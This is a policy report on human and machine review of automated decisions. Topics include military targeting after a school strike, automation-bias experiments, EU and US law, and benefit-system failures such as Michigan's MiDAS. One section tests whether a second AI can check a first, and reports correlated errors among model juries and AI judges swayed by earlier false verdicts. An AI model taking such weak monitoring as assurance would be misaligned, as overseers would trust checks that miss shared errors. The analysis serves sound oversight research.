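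Accounts from Gaza describe hurried approval more directly than anything known about Iran, where nobody has published review times. A higher pace makes superficial checks more likely, as the calculation shows, and automation bias could make them even less thorough. But the Minab strike doesn't show that approvers hurried. Even with an hour, a reviewer would have missed the error if he had only reread the outdated database entry. To catch it, he needed recent satellite images, a public map or the 2019 note. Reviewers under Robodebt had the same problem when they checked debts with the formula that had produced them.

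### The organisation around the software

RUSI attributes the strike to human error: old data, poor diligence in intelligence work and, probably, the cuts to civilian-harm staff. Lewis says that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Such errors happened long before Maven. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. That strike led the Biden administration to build up the teams that Hegseth later cut.

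Most of what is known about Minab fits this explanation. The software didn't create the wrong classification, disconnect the 2019 note from the main database or cut a team from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources weren't sure that a civilian-harm review would have caught the error, but such a review includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a site, and the school was easy to find.

Maven is still relevant because it changed how the work was organised. A person who spends hours assembling a target file by hand may notice a recent photograph that contradicts it. When software assembles the file in minutes, someone has to be explicitly assigned to check for such conflicts. Staff seem to have assumed that Maven was doing this, while Palantir says it never had that responsibility. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users' understanding of such tools often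 comes to differ from what the contract says.

According to Lewis, the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without that check, an army can't tell whether its tools are making strikes more accurate. The Pentagon may have learned a good deal from the unpublished Minab report, but Congress and other armies that use Maven, including NATO allies, haven't seen the findings and can't learn from them.

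### What US policy requires

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January of that year. It requires that the people who command or operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

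The directive deals with autonomous functions in weapons, such as a drone that can select its own target. It is less clear how the directive applies to software that only recommends targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, and that the official definition needs updating to include it.

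The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the public standard.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. The revision contrasts today's practice, in which a person initiates each action, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop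 for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

Moving from approval to monitoring would let strikes go ahead even when reviewers run out of time to read the files, because a commander would no longer have to approve each strike, only monitor the system and stop it if necessary.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about this. The company wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted that it allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. He then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. The weapons clause would have been largely redundant if US policy already required a person to approve every strike.

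Congress may make the rules firmer. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the military record the data and logic behind target selection and keep a register of failures and near misses. Those records could reveal much of what outsiders can't find out about Minab, if investigators get to see them. The committee also encouraged the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons. Negotiators from both chambers were still working on a final bill in October.

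### Why slowing down is costly

On 1 March, the second day of the war, an Iranian drone hit a US command post in Kuwait and killed six Army Reserve soldiers. An Army report calls the opening Iranian onslaught the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Commanders have good reason to fear delay, because the longer an army takes to find and destroy launchers, the more time its enemy has to use them. Faster targeting might not have saved these six soldiers, though, since the drone went undetected and a survivor has alleged that leaders ignored warnings about weak defences.

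Each side also has to consider what the other will do. If both armies took an hour to review each target, neither would gain an advantage and both would make fewer mistakes. But if one cuts its review to five minutes, it can strike first, so the other has reason to do the same. Trump's memorandum accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. When Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

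*The Politics of Speed*, a United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala, describes how military use of AI could start a war by mistake. Suppose one country's AI estimates a 70% chance of attack, and the country puts its forces on alert. The other country's AI classifies the alert as preparation for an attack, and that country's forces respond, which seems to confirm the first estimate. This feedback loop resembles the one in the flash crash, but there is no exchange to pause it. The article recommends deliberate delays, especially in nuclear command. A country that adopted delays alone would carry most of the risk, so they would be easier to accept if rivals agreed to them together.

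Some checks are worth making even without such an agreement. Counting only lives, a longer review is worthwhile if:

chance it prevents a wrong strike × deaths from that strike > chance the delay allows an enemy attack × deaths from that attack

The right-hand side can be large for a missile launcher that may fire and drive away within minutes, but it is close to zero for a building if staff review it before the war. The US wanted to hit many sites at once on the first day, but it could have spread the verification over a longer period beforehand. The school in Minab had been visibly separate from the base for about nine years, and checking it in January would have taken some staff time without delaying any strike.

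## Tests of whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias can lead reviewers into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, they take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, as some of the US staff who used Maven reportedly did. In an error of commission, they follow a machine's wrong advice despite other evidence against it. Psychologists were studying both errors in aviation long before caseworkers used risk scores.

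### Green's case against human oversight

Governments that adopt an algorithm usually promise that a person will oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) compared that promise with research on how people use algorithms. Green collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws and bills, official guidance, and papers about controversial US risk scores for defendants and families.

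Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone. An agency can get around such a rule by having an employee click "approve". Another fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, but Green found that officials often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as the matches actually were. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

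The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it, mostly by reviewers who can override the machine, understand how it works and weigh all the other evidence. Officials in courts and similar settings can usually override it already. Explanations of the machine's output don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong advice more. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

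Green's other objection is that a promise of oversight makes a bad tool look acceptable and moves the blame to junior staff. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system.

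He proposes a two-stage test before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would first publish its case for using the algorithm, with experimental evidence that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's consent.

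The first stage is the stronger one because it would force an agency to find out how many mistakes its reviewers catch, a figure that hardly any institution in the earlier cases has published. A vote offers less protection when a harsh policy is popular. Dutch members of parliament helped stir up the fear of fraud behind the childcare scandal, so they might well have approved the risk model.

### Experiments with risk scores

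Some of Green's evidence comes from his own experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, they built a model from the records of 47,141 US defendants released before trial, about 30% of whom had been arrested again or had missed their court date. Members of the public, recruited online, predicted what individual defendants would do, and others predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan.

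Almost every way of presenting the model's estimate made people's predictions more accurate, which is a good reason to use such tools. But participants couldn't judge the accuracy of the model or of their own predictions. They didn't rely on the model more where it performed better, and they responded to it in racially biased ways. Earlier studies that Green and Chen cite found that people who see an algorithm's advice still predict less accurately than the algorithm alone, so in those tasks, departing from the advice reduced accuracy overall.

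In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), Green and Chen asked 2,140 laypeople to make simulated government decisions, including whether to release defendants before trial. Judges making that decision have to weigh the risk of a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. Participants who saw a risk score gave risk more weight. According to Government Technology, a US news site, this widened the gap between Black and white defendants, and participants didn't seem to notice that their thinking had changed.

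A judge can reject individual risk scores and still come to care more about risk than the law intends, so an override button can't correct this problem. Accuracy tests wouldn't detect it either, since the scores may be correct.

The evidence from laypeople is mixed. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, participants did not anchor on the tool's predictions. They also often predicted that someone would be arrested again while putting the chance well below 50%. Studies that ask for a yes-or-no prediction may therefore reach different conclusions from studies that ask for a probability, even if people think the same way in both.

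### A test with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Beforehand, 528 other people had added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants from this group and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

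One group decided alone, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, but did not follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This small influence still changed which applicants were chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men, but with the generic AI they discriminated against both women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality. Professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as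 much with an AI as without one.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. The generic AI was also more accurate in the researchers' checks, so a participant who refused to discriminate could expect to earn less. Real recruiters may face the same conflict. In interviews, participants put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on the results of their choices.

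### Why the results differ

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. They showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction was attributed to an algorithm or an expert.

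The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. Their test for automation bias would also miss people who trust every confident prediction too much, whether it comes from a machine or an expert.

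Participants' motives and knowledge explain much of the remaining disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and these workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias had experts do tasks from their own field. When experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker.

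Military training may help as well. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed an AI's wrong advice on an identification task in about 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the general public. However, the cadets were answering a survey and did not have hundreds of targets to review. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a study of child-protection staff, notes that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others reduces it.

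That study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), is among the best evidence in favour of reviewers, because it observed real decisions. Allegheny County's software had shown staff some wrong scores for families. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and overrode many of the errors. They had taken the call about the child and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence independent of the score. By contrast, a police officer checking a facial recognition match has little more to go on at first than the two faces the software paired.

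Expertise therefore seems to help most when reviewers have their own information about the case and enough time to use it. Green's conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms fits offices that provide neither, but is too pessimistic about offices that provide both. He is right, though, that an agency should have to show whether its reviewers have that information and time.

### When review adds errors

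A reviewer who catches some errors can still make the results worse. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 30 of those errors leaves 70. If she also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, she adds 99 errors, for a total of 169.

| Decisions wrong before review | Errors before | Errors caught | New errors | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
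| 1% | 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 |
| 3% | 300 | 90 | 97 | 307 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × r > (1 − e) × w

Here e is the share of decisions that are wrong, r is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and w is the share of correct decisions she wrongly changes. This reviewer breaks even when about 3.2% of decisions are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, she must catch 99% of the errors or wrongly change fewer than one in 330 correct decisions.

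The more accurate the software becomes, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. Judging reviewers by how often they disagree with the software would then do damage, because most of their changes would be mistakes.

But a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than an unnecessary payment, as in Medicare's pilot. If reviewers can only change refusals to approvals, an agency might sensibly accept 99 unnecessary payments to reverse 30 wrongful refusals.

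### Checking a language model's work

Sam Relins and Daniel Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) that review fails for a more basic reason when the software is a language model. They start from the division of labour that makes a risk score workable. The software turns recorded facts into a number with a known error rate, and the official adds information the software doesn't have, without ever having to redo the calculation.

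A language model that reads a case file and writes an assessment does the official's own work. To find a mistake in its analysis, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out from the file. The tool saves her little or no time unless she skips that work, in which case she hasn't really checked the assessment. Relins and Birks conclude that an office can't have both the full time savings and meaningful oversight.

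Good writing makes a machine's mistakes harder to catch. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice more credible. Relins and Birks cite experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Sloppy reasoning in a colleague's report is often a warning sign, but a model can justify a wrong conclusion neatly.

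The argument is strong for open-ended assessments, but some work is much quicker to check than to do. Suppose a model condenses a 200-page file about a child into 40 statements and gives a page number for each. At two minutes a page, a social worker would need 400 minutes to read the whole file. Checking the 40 statements against the cited pages, at two minutes each, would take 80 minutes and should expose an invented injury or a wrong date.

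It won't expose a hospital visit on page 131 that the model left out. If she also reads 20 other pages at random, the check takes two hours, and she has only about a one in eight chance of reading that page. Asking the model for every mention of a hospital or an injury would be quicker, but it may miss that page again. She therefore saves time when checking for false statements, but little when checking for omissions.

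The same limit applies to programming. Automated tests can check code within seconds, but Relins and Birks cite a study in which code that passed its tests was often unfit for use. The tests covered only what someone had thought to specify. They are still worth running, because code that fails them can be rejected without further review.

Offices can also give the model a task that leaves the judgement to a person. If the social worker asks for a dated list of events with page numbers instead of an assessment of the risk, she keeps the part of the job that is hardest to check. Relins and Birks would treat even this as a general-purpose system, whose flaws carry over into whatever later relies on it. In their example, a summary of an incident report seems like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later use it to decide whether to raise a safeguarding concern.

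They recommend that police use narrow, purpose-built tools where these are adequate, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed tests for specific police tasks. This advice is sensible for assessments of suspects and victims, but it seems too broad for a tool that finds passages in a long interview transcript, because an officer can check each passage against the recording.

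### Designs for better review

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer, so that they can't rely on it. Green cites experiments in which this improved the combined result of person and machine. A caseworker, for example, would read a claim and record her decision, the software would then show its own, and a colleague would settle any disagreement.

This method requires her to do the whole job, so an office that used it for every claim would save no labour. It is best suited to the most serious decisions and a small random sample of the rest. The office could also use the rate of disagreement to decide where to look for faults, though a disagreement doesn't reveal who was wrong.

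Another remedy is to ask people for their reasons when they agree with the machine as well as when they disagree. The US housing department could have done this with SweetREX. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. Allegheny County has also made corrections take extra work, by requiring staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval.

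But if staff with long queues had to give a reason for every decision, they would soon paste in the same sentence each time. It would be more useful to have reviewers record on the form which document they had opened besides the machine's output, since managers can check that against the computer's log.

Reviewers also need time set aside for checking. People skip their own checks most readily when they have a lot on their minds, according to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how OpenAI's o4-mini had graded 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

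Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for points it had wrongly awarded, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Selective checking makes better use of limited time, provided that the AI's weaknesses are where reviewers expect them. Participants also wanted to know exactly what their job was, and an instruction to "oversee the AI" is too vague for that.

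None of these measures shows whether reviewers catch mistakes. To find out, an office can plant files that contain a known error but otherwise look like any others. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The office also needs to plant correct files, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The test has to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between about 15% and 52%. If they catch 30 of 100, the range narrows to between 22% and 40%. Reviewers would have to check about 1,000 correct files without a single wrong change to show that they wrongly change fewer than 0.3% of correct decisions, which is the break-even point in the first row of the table. One reviewer can't handle that many test files quickly, but an office with 200 reviewers could plant five with each of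 them.

Planted cases also keep reviewers alert, since someone who hasn't seen an error in months may stop looking. They need careful handling, because a fictitious order to stop a payment must never reach a real claimant. They also cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Giving reviewers their results may not be enough to teach them to catch errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

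An agency can run a randomised trial to test whether people and software together make better decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which a US judge received a risk score in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without one. A benefits office could answer Green's question for its own staff by randomly assigning claims to software alone, staff alone or both together, and comparing the decisions.

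### Whether a second AI can do the checking

A second AI can read every file, never gets tired and costs little, but it helps only if it notices the first one's mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this with juries of language models that picked the better of two answers. It compared a single vote with the majority of several.

With the smallest model, one vote was right 46.3% of the time and the majority of five was right 48.2% of the time. The correlation between errors is better evidence than this result, because a model that does worse than a coin toss wouldn't benefit from voting even if its votes were independent. The correlation runs from 0, when votes go wrong independently, to 1, when they always go wrong together. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes by models in the small model's family, Qwen3, and still 0.66 to 0.71 for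 the more accurate MiniMax models.

Yang and colleagues model this by letting the chance of a correct vote, q, vary from case to case, so that some cases are easy for every copy and others are hard for every copy:

q ~ Beta(p × s, (1 − p) × s), where s = 1 ÷ ρ − 1

Here p is the accuracy of a single vote and ρ is the correlation between votes. The formula's predictions were within two percentage points of the juries' actual accuracy. If five votes are each right 90% of the time and are independent, the formula predicts that the majority will be right 99.1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, that falls to 90.5%, hardly better than one vote.

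Mixing models from different companies did not restore independence when they all received the same prompt. Letting two models debate changed more verdicts. One small model scored 89.7% after debating a much stronger one, but the stronger model scored 90.0% on the same test without debating, so an office might as well have used only the stronger model.

An AI checker can also defer to an earlier verdict, much as people do. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false verdict from a first screening could change an AI judge's decision even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing this influence also removed some helpful corrections. An office could instead have the second AI record its own verdict before showing it the first, as with human reviewers.

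A second AI used this way could help a small staff by choosing which files they read. Suppose it flags 60 of the 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, along with 2% of the correct decisions. Staff would then read 258 files instead of 10,000. At ten minutes per file, that would take about six people one seven-hour day, rather than 238 people. About 23% of the files they read would contain an error, compared with 1% of all the files.

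The other 40 errors never reach them. If the second AI shares most of the first one's blind spots and flags only 10 errors, 90 go out unseen, and the office may be more confident in them because two systems agreed. Giving the second AI different evidence would probably reduce this overlap more than using a different brand of model. For example, a program that compares a benefit decision with the claimant's payslips can catch a wrong income figure that several models would all accept if they read the same faulty record.

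## Laws that require a person in the decision

Reviewers catch more of a machine's mistakes when they have time and their own evidence, but few laws guarantee either. European law restricts decisions that software makes without a person. American constitutional law entitles people to reasons and a hearing when the government takes something from them, whether software or an official made the decision. In 2026 Britain and New Zealand made it easier to automate decisions without human involvement, while Australia's Senate voted to let assessors overrule an algorithm.

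### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. These decisions include refusing a benefit, which has a legal effect, and automatically refusing an online loan application, which the law gives as an example.

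Article 22 still allows an organisation to automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can at least demand that a human step in, give their own side and contest the decision. Under the third, the authorising law must include safeguards for the person's rights. Benefit and tax offices mostly have to rely on the third exception, as Germany's tax offices do for automatic tax assessments, so they generally need a law in place before they can automate these decisions.

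The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole. A bank could buy a score from another company, have an employee refuse everyone below a cut-off, and say a person had decided. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the decisions.

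The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA owed the woman no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases, and that companies could get around Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation.

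This test depends on how much of the decision the software determines, regardless of who signs it. By the same reasoning, Australia's aged-care tool makes automated decisions. The Dutch childcare model is harder to classify, because officials reviewed the parents it selected before cutting their benefit, so Article 22 might well not have covered its score.

In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an understandable explanation of how the agency used their data to reach a result. Handing over a formula isn't enough. If the agency claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator examines the material and decides how much the person may see.

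The European Commission has since proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text left the change out, which suggests that they had doubts too.

### What the AI Act asks of public bodies

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, points out that these include systems public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits. The duties cover decision support as well as automated decisions, so an agency can't avoid them by having an official sign each decision. But the Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules people wrote, so it probably wouldn't cover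 Robodebt's averaging, although Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind.

Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The experiments on reviewers found that knowing about this bias often isn't enough to prevent it. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs overseers catch.

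The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency using the system, its "deployer", to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk, and tell people that it is using the system on them. The agency remains free to organise its own staff, and the article sets no minimum time per case, so a trained official with the power to override the system could still have one minute for each file.

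A public body must also assess the system's effects on people's rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the body to list the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, and its plans for human oversight and handling complaints, and then to report the results to the supervising authority. Such a list might have prompted Amsterdam to test its welfare model on parents, the group it overlooked. However, the body only has to describe the risks, so it could complete the assessment without measuring an error rate.

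Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people seriously affected by a decision can ask the agency to explain the AI's role and the decision's main elements, even if an official made the decision based on the AI's output. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, argues that people can't challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, the right will probably have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

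Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. It explains that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Rule | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | May 2018 | Applies |
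| AI Act's bans on certain practices | Mostly February 2025 | Apply |
| Oversight, deployers' duties and impact assessment for new benefit systems | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| The same duties for public bodies' existing systems | 2 August 2030 at the latest | Postponed |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper | Unclear |

The regulation did not change the start date of Article 86. But the right in that article covers only listed high-risk systems, and the rules that class a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

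The 2030 date creates a bad incentive. If an office introduces a risk score in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it can run the score for nearly three years before the duties apply. An office that introduces the same score a month later has to comply immediately.

The same regulation makes it easier to test for harmful bias by letting agencies use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it, but it doesn't require them to test.

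### Notice, reasons and a hearing in the US

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government must hold a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare benefits. The Constitution forbids the government to take people's property without "due process of law", and the court applied this rule to welfare. The recipient must get notice with reasons, a chance to answer the evidence, and a decision from someone impartial. The hearing has to come first because a person who lives on the benefit would otherwise have nothing to live on while fighting to get it back.

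Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It told judges to weigh the person's interest against the government's, and to consider the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it. A program's error rate, once someone has measured it, therefore affects how much protection the government owes people.

A 1988 law on computer matching bars agencies from cutting off someone's benefits over a mismatch between databases until they have verified the mismatch and let the person respond, according to Reuben Steiger's opinion piece *The Algorithm Said No* in The Contrarian. Robodebt did almost the reverse by treating a person's silence as confirmation.

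### Michigan's false fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud without a person involved. MiDAS compared their claims with employers' records. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, which causes the same kind of error as Robodebt's averaging.

When the figures didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that people stopped checking once they had found work. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS found them guilty of fraud. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

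Steiger writes that an audit found 93% of the program's flags wrong. The figure is narrower than that. It comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without a person, about 21,000 of which turned out to be false. It doesn't cover every claim the program flagged, and a fuller review in 2017 produced a somewhat lower figure:

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
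|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these make about 44,000 false findings. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, though they may have handled different kinds of cases. More than two in five of the findings involving staff were still wrong.

Claimants had a right to appeal, but many first heard of the accusation when the state seized their money, long after the deadline. In 2019 a federal appeals court let some of them continue a lawsuit against officials over the lack of notice and hearings. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate case, seven years after the automatic findings stopped.

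### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Nurses in Arkansas used to judge how many hours of home care disabled people needed under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. From 2016, a nurse still asked the assessment questions, but an algorithm turned the answers into hours and the nurse couldn't change the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32.

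A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's letters didn't explain the cuts adequately. In 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because officials had adopted it without properly consulting the public. Neither ruling depended on whether the algorithm assigned the right number of hours. Preparing to defend the system in court revealed errors in how it handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. These errors affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

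Steiger's main complaint is that these rights work only when someone sues, and the people who lose benefits are often the least able to. A win can also come too late. In Indiana, an automated system cut off Omega Young's benefits because she missed an appointment while in hospital. She had cancer, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

### Rules for US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office set common rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Like the SCHUFA ruling, this definition includes systems whose advice an official formally adopts.

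Agencies must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor it and train the people who oversee it. Where appropriate, they must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

On paper, the White House memorandum combines more kinds of protection than Article 22 does, but it gives an injured person little to sue over and doesn't bind state agencies such as those in Michigan and Arkansas. State laws could fill that gap. Colorado passed one guaranteeing notice, explanation and human review for some automated decisions. Steiger reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department joined one of Elon Musk's companies in a lawsuit challenging the law, and that Colorado weakened it within weeks, before any court had ruled.

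### Britain's move from a ban to safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but later replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since 5 February 2026, the Act has allowed organisations to automate most significant decisions. They must tell the person affected about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes this as a change from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

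Tighter rules still apply to sensitive data. A decision that relies even partly on health records, for example, can be fully automatic only with explicit consent, or with both a legal or contractual basis and a substantial public interest. Many disability benefit decisions will fall under these rules.

The Act counts a decision as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement, which includes cases where an official approves a file without reading it. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, issue regulations that define meaningful involvement. They could use this power to require enough time and evidence for a real check, or to count a thirty-second glance as meaningful.

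The government argued that organisations had avoided useful automation because they found the old rule hard to interpret. Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group objected that people would have to fight bad decisions after they were made. The European Commission also looked closely at the change when it reviewed whether personal data could keep flowing freely to Britain, according to Mondaq.

The government's argument is good for decisions that give people what they asked for, where a compulsory check takes time and prevents little harm. It is weaker for refusals, because only one of the four safeguards, the duty to inform, applies without the person having to act.

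### New Zealand's automated benefit reviews

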